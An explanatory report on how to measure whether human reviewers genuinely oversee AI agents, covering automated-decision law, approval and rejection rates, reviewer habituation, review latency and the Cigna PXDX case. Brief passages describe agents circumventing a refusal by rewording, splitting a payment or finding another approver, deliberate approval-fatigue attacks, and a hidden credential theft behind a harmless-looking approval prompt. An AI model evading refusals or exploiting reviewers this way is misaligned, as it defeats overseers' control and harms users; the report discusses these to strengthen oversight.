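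Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, rejection rate or review time. A provider could build a system that is easy to stop, and the company that buys it could still give reviewers only ten seconds per case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. Article 14's duty is also not yet in effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

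According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019), Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already sets strict conditions on decisions with legal or similarly serious effects when no human takes part or a human merely rubber-stamps the result. Where the law allows such decisions, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) cites European guidance that this intervention must come from someone with "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

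Rubber-stamping therefore has legal consequences. A lender that says its officers make the decisions is claiming that Article 22's conditions don't apply, and its approval records are evidence for or against that claim.

The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on February 5, 2026, and turned a general ban with narrow exceptions into a more permissive system based on safeguards. A UK employer can now usually either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or automate it with safeguards.

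### What regulators advise

None of these laws sets a target for any rate. Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer needs authority to change the outcome, training in the system's logic and limits, and the relevant facts of the case. The reviewer must also act before the decision takes effect. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough.

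That expectation conflicts with several methods recommended under the other views. A manager who has 48 hours to reverse an action reviews it after it has taken effect. In a random trial where half of the cases skip review, those cases become solely automated decisions. This hardly matters for small refunds, since the rule covers only decisions with serious effects, but the ICO's examples of such decisions include freezing a bank account over suspected fraud.

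A reviewer can also be involved in some decisions and not in others. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on recruitment, describes software that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager looks at the green candidates first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager makes each one.

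A pooled disagreement rate can hide the fact that a manager never overrules the software's red ratings. Suppose the software rates 120 candidates red and 80 green, and the manager turns down all the red candidates and 24 of the green ones. The manager has disagreed with the software in 12% of cases, which looks like independent judgment, but every disagreement was over a green rating. To find the problem, the employer has to calculate the disagreement rate separately for red and green ratings.

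The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the most detailed advice on measurement in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment rather than as a test of legal compliance, and sets no target for any of the measures.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. It also acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent workflow once there are many.

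Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on October 7, 2026. The part on oversight and risk management systems applies from October 2027, and the part on controls over an AI system's life cycle from October 2028, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the 2025 proposal as a statement of supervisory expectations. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) notes the proposal placed human oversight among the life-cycle controls. MAS has also worked with the industry on a framework called SAFR, which Fintech News Singapore calls a potential approach to authorizing agents' actions, bringing in a person, and recording consequential decisions.

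| Text | Status | What it asks organizations to measure or record |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No rate; people must be able to override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now | No rate; human involvement must be more than a rubber stamp |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Binding since February 2026 | No rate; human involvement must be meaningful |
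| ICO guidance | Advice, published as a draft | The person's part in each decision |
| EDPS checklist | Advice | Error detection rate, override frequency, disagreement between reviewers, reaction time, responses to planted anomalies |
| IMDA framework | Advice | Override rates and response times |
| MAS guidelines, as proposed in 2025 | Supervisory expectations | Degree of human involvement, as part of a system's risk rating |

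### Evidence of real authority

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The person overseeing the system needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the job. An operator can't tell directly from an approval log whether a workplace meets these conditions, and so needs other evidence.

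Time is the easiest to check. If examining a refund properly takes four minutes, a reviewer can examine at most 105 in a seven-hour shift. A reviewer who receives 300 can examine at most 35% of them properly, and very short review times would suggest that the reviewer isn't examining every refund properly. The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight work.

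To test whether reviewers have enough information, the operator can give a careful colleague the same screen and some proposals that are known to be wrong. If the colleague can't find the errors either, the problem is the screen. For competence, the checklist's test is to have people periodically decide cases without the system's help, because someone who can't reach a sound decision alone is poorly placed to overrule the system.

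A reviewer has the power to stop an action only if refusing it keeps it from happening later. After a refusal, an agent might reword the request, split a $900 payment into three, or reach a second reviewer who approves it. The operator should follow up each refusal and count how many blocked actions happened anyway. The checklist also calls for the authority to halt the whole system, because repeatedly refusing the same faulty payment does not fix its cause. Some overseers can neither stop an action nor halt the system. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied it, according to the EDPS.

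Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without being punished, as the ICO said in the 2019 advice covered by Data Protection Report. Most of the evidence of whether they can is outside the log, in their performance targets and in what happened to colleagues who refused often. The operator can also count how many refusals a manager reversed. If a manager reverses 18 of 20, the reviewer is only advising the manager, who makes the decisions.

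A record of disagreement should include cases where the reviewer objected but approved anyway. An operator can find these cases by having reviewers record their own judgment first. The EDPS checklist also recommends that two people independently oversee decisions with serious effects, with a set procedure for settling disagreements.

A reviewer's intentions are the hardest condition to verify, and a reviewer can have every power on the list without using it for the people affected. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research center in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

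### Does a near-zero rejection rate prove rubber-stamping?

Two hypothetical queues each contain 10,000 proposals. In both, the reviewer recognizes 90% of the wrong proposals and never thinks a sound one is wrong. In the first queue, the agent is rarely wrong and the reviewer rejects every proposal they think is wrong. In the second, the agent is often wrong, but a manager demands an explanation for each rejection, so the reviewer rejects only 1% of the proposals they think are wrong.

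| | Errors are rare | Refusals are discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 (0.1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Wrong proposals the reviewer notices | 9 | 900 |
| Proposals refused | 9 | 9 |
| Rejection rate | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 1 | 991 |

The queues have the same rejection rate, so the rate can't show which one has a reviewer with real authority. Even a rate of zero proves little over a short period, because the first reviewer has about a 41% chance of rejecting nothing in any given 1,000 proposals.

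Regulators also hope to see a low rate in a good system. The EDPS checklist says that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly has design flaws and should not go into production until the organization has dealt with the risks.

Poland's employment service had something like the second queue. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much support each would get. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under a ban, the override rate would stay near zero no matter how often the algorithm was wrong.

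An audit of approved proposals would find that about 0.01% of approvals are wrong in the first queue and 9.9% in the second. But an inattentive reviewer would also approve many errors, so the audit alone can't show that a manager's pressure is the cause. To show that, the operator has to compare how many errors the reviewer notices with how many the reviewer rejects. In the second queue, the reviewer notices 90% of the errors and rejects 0.9%. If the operator ran a test with planted errors and scored only rejections, they would see only the 0.9% and might retrain a reviewer who already notices most of the errors.

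High agreement needs the same follow-up. An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether officers were using their own judgment. Without knowing how often VioGén was right, we can't rule out either explanation. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO's 2019 advice was that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed the case.

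### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

The most serious objection to this view is that requiring a reviewer can do harm. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also found that the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

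This can leave people worse off, as in UK recruitment. The ICO found that most employers believed their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones. An employer who believes a person is deciding has no reason to offer the safeguards for automated decisions. A rejected candidate could therefore get neither a proper human decision nor the right to contest an automated one.

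Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and often issued debt notices where the two differed. The EDPS reports that staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but that performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy and many staff processed them without a proper review.

The reviewer can also end up with the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She wrote in 2019 that the human in an automated system may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes this passage and adds that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of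 it.

The reviewer who receives 300 refunds and has time to examine 105 is in this position. The log shows their approval on at least 195 refunds they had no time to examine, so a record meant to establish accountability identifies the wrong person as responsible. The EDPS recommends that, after a missed alert, organizations ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle, instead of why one person failed to act.

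Defenders of review reply that these failures are a reason to prove that oversight works, not to remove it. Taking the staff out of Robodebt, for example, would not have made its debt notices more accurate. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) agrees that a human can be present without exercising judgment. He wants public agencies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it, and to ensure that staff can use their right to override it in practice.

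Green proposes a similar remedy. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then have a democratic body review both. The main difference is that Green would not let the agency use the algorithm while that evidence is missing, whereas an operator who only promises to improve its reviews can keep an agent running in the meantime.

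The reply is also weaker if human oversight keeps failing when tested. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent that acts without approval but shuts down safely in tests may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person to take over. An operator whose reviewers keep failing could narrow the agent's permissions and openly treat its decisions as automated, with the safeguards that automated decisions require.

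A named executive could still be responsible for the agent if they set its limits, saw the test results and had the power to withdraw it. But this would do little for a loan applicant whose circumstances the executive never considered. The ICO doesn't count designing a system as meaningful involvement in its decisions, because design happens long before any particular person's case comes up.

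## Why approval rates rise and what approval latency shows

When an agent's approval rate rises, an operator who relies on the agent's record concludes that it is nearly ready to work alone, while an operator who tests reviewers considers that they may have stopped reading the proposals.

Suppose the shop's reviewer refused 100 of the agent's first 1,000 proposals but only 60 of its latest 1,000, so approval rose from 90% to 94%. The agent may have improved. The reviewer may have learned when to trust it, and stopped refusing sound proposals that only looked odd. Or the reviewer may have stopped looking, and now approves 40% of proposals unread. If the reviewer leaves one comment with each refusal and none with an approval, the three explanations predict:

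| | Before | Agent improved | Reviewer learned when to trust it | Reviewer stopped looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 90% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Comments | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 60 | 17 | 60 | 36 |
| Sound proposals refused | 40 | 43 | 0 | 24 |
| Errors left to find later | 40 | 11 | 40 | 64 |
| Catch rate on planted errors | 60% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
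| Active review time | | Unchanged | Unchanged, or lower where the agent is reliable | 40% lower |

The approval rate and the comments are the same in all three cases. The errors that surface later differ, if people find them. Planted errors show whether the reviewer still looks, but not whether the agent has improved or the reviewer's judgment has. To find out, the shop could give a sample of the latest proposals to a colleague who has never worked with the agent. A newcomer who judges as the reviewer once did should approve about 94% if the agent has improved and about 90% if it hasn't.

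Learning and inattention can also occur in the same person. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools, adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Some also let their oversight slip without noticing at the time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue.

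### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* looked for this change in public software projects on GitHub. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) at least ten times over about seven months in 2025. The study split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, and sorted all 11,429 reviews into ten bands, from reviewers' first reviews to their latest.

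| Measure | Early | Late | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Approval rate | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last bands |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last bands |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last bands |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last bands |
| Median latency | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

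The two approval figures reflect the same trend, since the average is about 29% for the first five bands and about 37% for the last five. Neither is comparable with the shop's 95%, because many of these reviews contain only comments.

The trend was also far from universal. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

Several findings in the study suggest that people began to treat agents differently. Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. The median size of pull requests stayed flat, which makes it less likely that the agents had moved to simpler work. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each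 of Copilot, Codex and Devin.

This evidence doesn't rule out that approval rates rose because the agents' code got better. Developers updated all four of the study's main agents during 2025, so similar rises for three of them could mean that all three improved. The study also reports that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and a median of 17 reviews per person is little data for separating the two effects.

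#### What the fall in comments can show

*Habituation at the Gate* relies most on comments as evidence. Reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less (a rank correlation of −0.56). The paper argues that this fits reflexive approval better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting just as deeply.

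People mostly comment when they find something to say, and better code gives them less to say. This weakens the argument, which uses comments as a measure of inspection. The share of reviews that did not end in approval fell from 72.1% in the first band to 57.6% in the last. If approvals carried no inline comments, the other reviews averaged 1.40 comments each in the first band (1.01 ÷ 0.721) and 1.37 in the last (0.79 ÷ 0.576). The drop in comments could therefore come almost entirely from the rise in approvals, in which case it adds very little evidence about the cause of that rise. Under the same assumption, words per non-approving review fell by about 9%, from 25.8 to 23.4, which is a weaker sign of declining effort than the 28% fall reported in the study.

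The study has no direct measure of code quality over time, an acknowledged limitation. We therefore can't tell whether reviewers let through more or fewer faults in July than in January. Researchers could check by hiding the dates and outcomes of pull requests from both months and asking new reviewers to look for faults. If the July code had far fewer faults, the extra approvals would be deserved.

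Comparing approval rates within a single day would also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking how acceptance rates shift as people tire. An agent rarely improves during a working day, so if a reviewer accepts more of the same kind of proposal late in the day, fatigue is a better explanation than improvement in the agent. Anthropic's paid testers, for instance, caught fewer planted commands later in a session. This comparison needs a similar mix of work in the morning and the afternoon.

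#### Work that nobody reviewed

Approval rates also exclude pull requests that no one reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific AI users account for it.

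Other data reflect better on reviewers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, yet merged faster. The paper suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower and easier to assess. All three studies mainly compare kinds of work rather than following individual reviewers, so they can't show whether reviewers become careless with experience.

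### From approving each step to watching the agent

Some experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users go from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

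These users would probably interrupt less if they had stopped caring. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to monitoring, and step in when something goes wrong. A user who is asked to approve each command has little reason to interrupt, because refusing the next one has the same effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, put more weight on how small the increase was. These users interrupted four more times per 100 turns, though they had given up many chances to refuse a command.

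Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight because users interrupt for different reasons. When Anthropic had its model classify those reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The figures cover only people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

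Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits with an improved agent more than with less attentive users, although a model rated both task difficulty and success.

When users monitor an agent instead of approving each action, the approval log no longer records part of their oversight. The log looks the same whether a user is watching closely or is away, so the operator also needs to record interruptions and whether they came in time. Monitoring works for a long task that the user can stop halfway, but an agent can send a payment before anyone reacts. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API are irreversible, but monitoring is least able to replace approval beforehand for those actions.

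### When the work outgrows the reviewers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

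| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved silently | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Judging by their written comments, reviewers were still looking at the pull requests. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds. Individual reviewers seem to have commented about as much as before, across twice as much work. A manager who saw only the falling percentage might blame habituation and order more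 training, when the company needed more reviewers or fewer pull requests.

He and colleagues also measured what happened after approval, which *Habituation at the Gate* did not. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. If the extra silent approvals had let through many serious faults, at least one of these measures should probably have risen.

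This is only weak evidence that human review had become unnecessary. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for. Reverts per developer still rose 1.4 times, and their share fell only because total output rose faster (1.8 times in the same estimate). The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers merge faulty code too. He and colleagues call the bug-fix comparison only suggestive. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures can miss defects and maintenance problems, so they can't rule out some harm to quality.

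Later errors are also counted only if somebody notices them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the reports that showed whether the affected user had noticed the harm, 10% of users had noticed it only later and 8% were still unaware of it. The true shares are probably higher, because unnoticed harm rarely gets reported.

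### How waiting time grows near full load

Doubling a reviewer's load also affects approval latency, which combines waiting time with active review time. *Habituation at the Gate* measures latency from the opening of a pull request to its review. Most of the 13.5 hours must be waiting, since few people would spend that long reading one pull request. The study did not measure waiting and active review separately, so its claim that active review became shorter while the queue grew is an inference.

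A simple queue shows how much latency can change without any change in how people review. Suppose one reviewer takes requests in order and needs four minutes for each on average, so they can handle 15 an hour. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. Let *t* be the average review time and *ρ* the load, meaning requests per hour divided by the 15 the reviewer can handle. In the standard model of such a queue, which assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution,

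average waiting time = *t* × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

| Requests per hour | Load | Average wait | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 13.5 | 90% | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 14.25 | 95% | 76 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 14.85 | 99% | 6.6 hours | 6.7 hours |

Raising a reviewer's load from 50% to 80% of capacity adds 4.5 requests an hour and 12 minutes of waiting, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds just over half a request an hour and more than five hours of waiting. This happens because a reviewer can't save idle time for later. When several requests arrive together, the reviewer clears the backlog in the gaps that follow, and near full load there are almost no gaps. At 100% or more, the backlog keeps growing.

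A heavier load can increase latency even if the reviewer pays just as much attention. If a reviewer's load doubles from 45% to 90%, as it might have for some people at He and colleagues' company, the average wait rises from about 3.3 minutes to 36, eleven times as long. For latency to become 3.5 times as long, as it did in *Habituation at the Gate*, the load would only have to rise from 60% to about 89%.

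But the queue gives reviewers a reason to pay less attention. At 95% load, a reviewer who cuts their reading time from four minutes to two lowers the load to 47.5%, and average latency falls from 80 minutes to just under 4. This looks like a large improvement on a dashboard, so an operator who sets a latency target without recording active review time may end up rewarding reviewers for skimming.

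An attacker could overload the queue on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, or habituation to prompts. A flood of harmless requests would have this effect and also delay a dangerous request until the reviewer was in a hurry.

### What a median hides

Operators often summarize latency with a median, the value that half of the decisions fall below. Suppose that of 100 approvals, 45 took three seconds, 10 took four minutes and 45 took ten hours. Only 10 approvals took the median time of four minutes, so the median would wrongly suggest a careful reviewer with a short queue. No approval took close to the average of about 4.5 hours. The 10th percentile (three seconds) and the 90th percentile (ten hours) show both the near-instant approvals and the neglected requests.

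Anthropic's usage data contain a real example, although it concerns how long the agent works rather than how long people take to approve. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds for months. Over roughly the same period, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The system has to record when a request arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when they decided, so that reading time can be separated from waiting time. The time from opening to decision is only an upper limit on reading time, because the reviewer may leave the request open while working in another window. It is therefore better for detecting decisions that were too fast than for confirming that the reviewer took care.

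#### Setting a minimum reading time

An operator can set a minimum plausible reading time for each type of action by planting errors in some cases and timing careful colleagues on the same screens that reviewers use. If the fastest colleague who finds the errors takes 20 seconds to compare a refund with its order, an approval after three seconds should be checked. For batch approvals, the operator should divide the total time by the number of items.

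The share of approvals flagged as too fast also limits how many errors the reviewer can catch. If 40% of approvals took less time than anyone needs to find an error, and errors are spread evenly across proposals, the reviewer can catch at most about 60% of the errors.

A flag doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since they may have read the same proposal earlier or discussed it with a colleague. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, which could help them review faster without reviewing less well. Yan's participants averaged about eight seconds per decision and still refused around 60% of the actions that overstepped the task. The minimum review time therefore has to fit the decision, and a minimum set for short plain-language requests would be far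 too low for a database migration.

### Cigna's medical reviews

The best-known dispute over review times involves a health insurer and an algorithm much older than AI agents. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by the American insurer Cigna. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that condition. When they didn't match, it proposed a denial for a company doctor to sign, so approving the proposal meant refusing to pay the claim.

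According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patients' records.

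Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It also disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them. In a court filing from May 2025, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

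The number of decisions gives a rough check on review time that doesn't depend on the disputed average. The documents attributed 121,000 denials to one doctor in the first two months of 2022. Someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had about 9.5 seconds for each. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about these counts. If the counts are right, the doctor perhaps had time to glance at two codes, but not to study each patient's history.

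Whether nine seconds is enough depends on what the doctor was supposed to decide. Checking that a code is missing from a list takes a moment, and software can do it alone, but judging whether a patient needed a test may require reading the medical file. ProPublica describes a patient whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

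Few wrong denials would have come to light this way. ProPublica reports that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so a low number of reversals would be weak evidence of the doctors' accuracy. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard that counted how many of these cases they had handled but didn't measure whether their decisions were right.

No court has decided who is right. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let two other claims proceed in part, one for breach of the insurer's duties to its members and one under state competition law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. They proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

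### Why a slow approval does not prove care

Extra review time helps only when the reviewer can see the relevant evidence. Cigna's doctors could not have learned anything from a patient's file by spending ten minutes on a claim with only the codes on the screen. Zhong and colleagues give an example from software, in which a coding agent requests approval to run an ordinary command that builds a program, but one of the program's components is malicious and copies the user's private login key. The prompt shows only the harmless-looking build command, so a user who studies it for five minutes is no more likely to spot the theft than one who responds immediately.

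Reviewers can also spend longer on the right material without checking it better. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. In *Habituation at the Gate*, approval had almost no correlation with latency (0.08, which could easily be due to chance).

An operator can find out whether review time matters in a queue by comparing how long reviewers spend on planted errors with whether they catch them. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of planted errors when they decide within 20 seconds, 60% when they take between 20 seconds and two minutes, and 60% when they take longer. The operator would have reason to question the quick approvals, but requiring everyone to spend five minutes would probably lengthen the queue without catching more errors. The comparison only works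 for errors of similar difficulty, because reviewers may spend longer on the hardest ones and still miss them.

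## Whether rejections and modifications improve the work

A log of rejections and modifications records when reviewers disagreed with an agent, but not whether they were right. A team can cite a 20% modification rate as proof that the agent needs reviewers or dismiss the same changes as fussiness, depending on whether it wants to keep the reviewers. Someone has to look at what the reviewers changed to settle the question.

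### Four kinds of modification

Suppose the shop's agent also drafts replies to customers who ask for refunds, and each reply states an amount. A reviewer's changes could be of four kinds, and each calls for a different response:

| Kind of change | Example | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of a material error | The agent offers $90 on an $80 order, and the reviewer makes it $80 | Fix the cause, and keep the review while such errors are common |
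| Added context | The customer has phoned to say that half the order arrived, so the reviewer halves the refund | Put phone notes where the agent can read them |
| Style preference | The reviewer replaces "Sorry about this" with "Please accept our apologies" | Give the agent a style guide, or leave the wording alone |
| New error | The reviewer misreads the order and cuts a correct $80 refund to $60 | Train the reviewer or improve the screen |

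An error is material if sending the reply would have done real harm. The shop should decide in advance which errors count, such as any wrong recipient or any amount off by more than $5. Otherwise, people will be tempted to call an error material whenever doing so supports their side.

Corrections and added context both improve the reply, but only corrections show that the agent misused information it had, as when it offers $90 on an $80 order. An agent that doesn't know about a phone call may have reasoned well, and a better model would make the same offer. An edit that fixes the amount but names the wrong customer should count as both a correction and a new error.

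### Why edit distance cannot sort them

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It is easy to calculate, but it is a poor measure of how bad a draft was. Changing a refund from $40 to $400 has an edit distance of 1, while rewriting a polite apology might have a distance of 200.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-character correction to a coding agent's work. The agent had left a version number at "3.0.0-alpha01", and someone had to change it to "3.0.0-alpha02" before the new release. Filtering out small edits would have excluded this correction.

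Comparing important fields separately, such as the amount and the recipient, would draw attention to one-digit changes, but it wouldn't show whether the changes were right, because edit distance is the same in both directions. Correcting a wrong $90 to $80 has a distance of 1, and so does changing a correct $80 to $90.

Edit distance measures how much people rewrite. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, which commonly used edit distance and message length. In pilots at clinics, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before anyone sent them. Yet raters often judged AI-written replies to be at least as informative and clear as clinicians' replies.

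These findings are compatible because most of the studies used simulated or anonymized messages, and a rater who doesn't know the patient can't tell what is missing from a draft. If a physician adds a paragraph about the patient's latest test results, the edit distance will be large even if every sentence in the draft was correct.

### Reason codes and a blind check

The shop can start by having reviewers choose a reason whenever they change or refuse a proposal. A short list is enough:

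| Code | When the reviewer chooses it |
|---|---|
| Wrong | The proposal conflicts with information the agent had |
| Missing information | The decision depends on a fact the agent couldn't see, which the reviewer writes down |
| Style | The original would have been acceptable |
| Not wanted | Nothing is wrong, but nobody needs the action any more |
| Unsure | The reviewer couldn't tell and chose the safer course |

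There is no code for errors that reviewers introduce, because they don't introduce them knowingly. Reviewers may also choose "wrong" over "style" because it makes their work look more necessary. The shop therefore needs someone else to check a random sample.

For each sampled modification, a colleague receives the original and the changed version in random order, without being told which is which. The colleague also receives the records that the agent had, and marks each version as acceptable or unacceptable:

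| Original | Changed version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | Correction |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | Style preference |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | New error |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Failed correction |

The colleague then sees any extra fact the reviewer wrote down and marks both versions again. If the colleague finds the original unacceptable only after seeing that fact, the reviewer added context. Someone should confirm the fact in a sample of these cases, for instance by checking the phone log, because otherwise a reviewer could justify any change by mentioning a phone call.

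A similar check works for rejections, with what happened after the rejection replacing the changed version. Sometimes the original action will have run anyway because, as Jarmak points out, a system can record a rejection without blocking the action. If the result depends on how a customer would have reacted, the colleague can only give an opinion.

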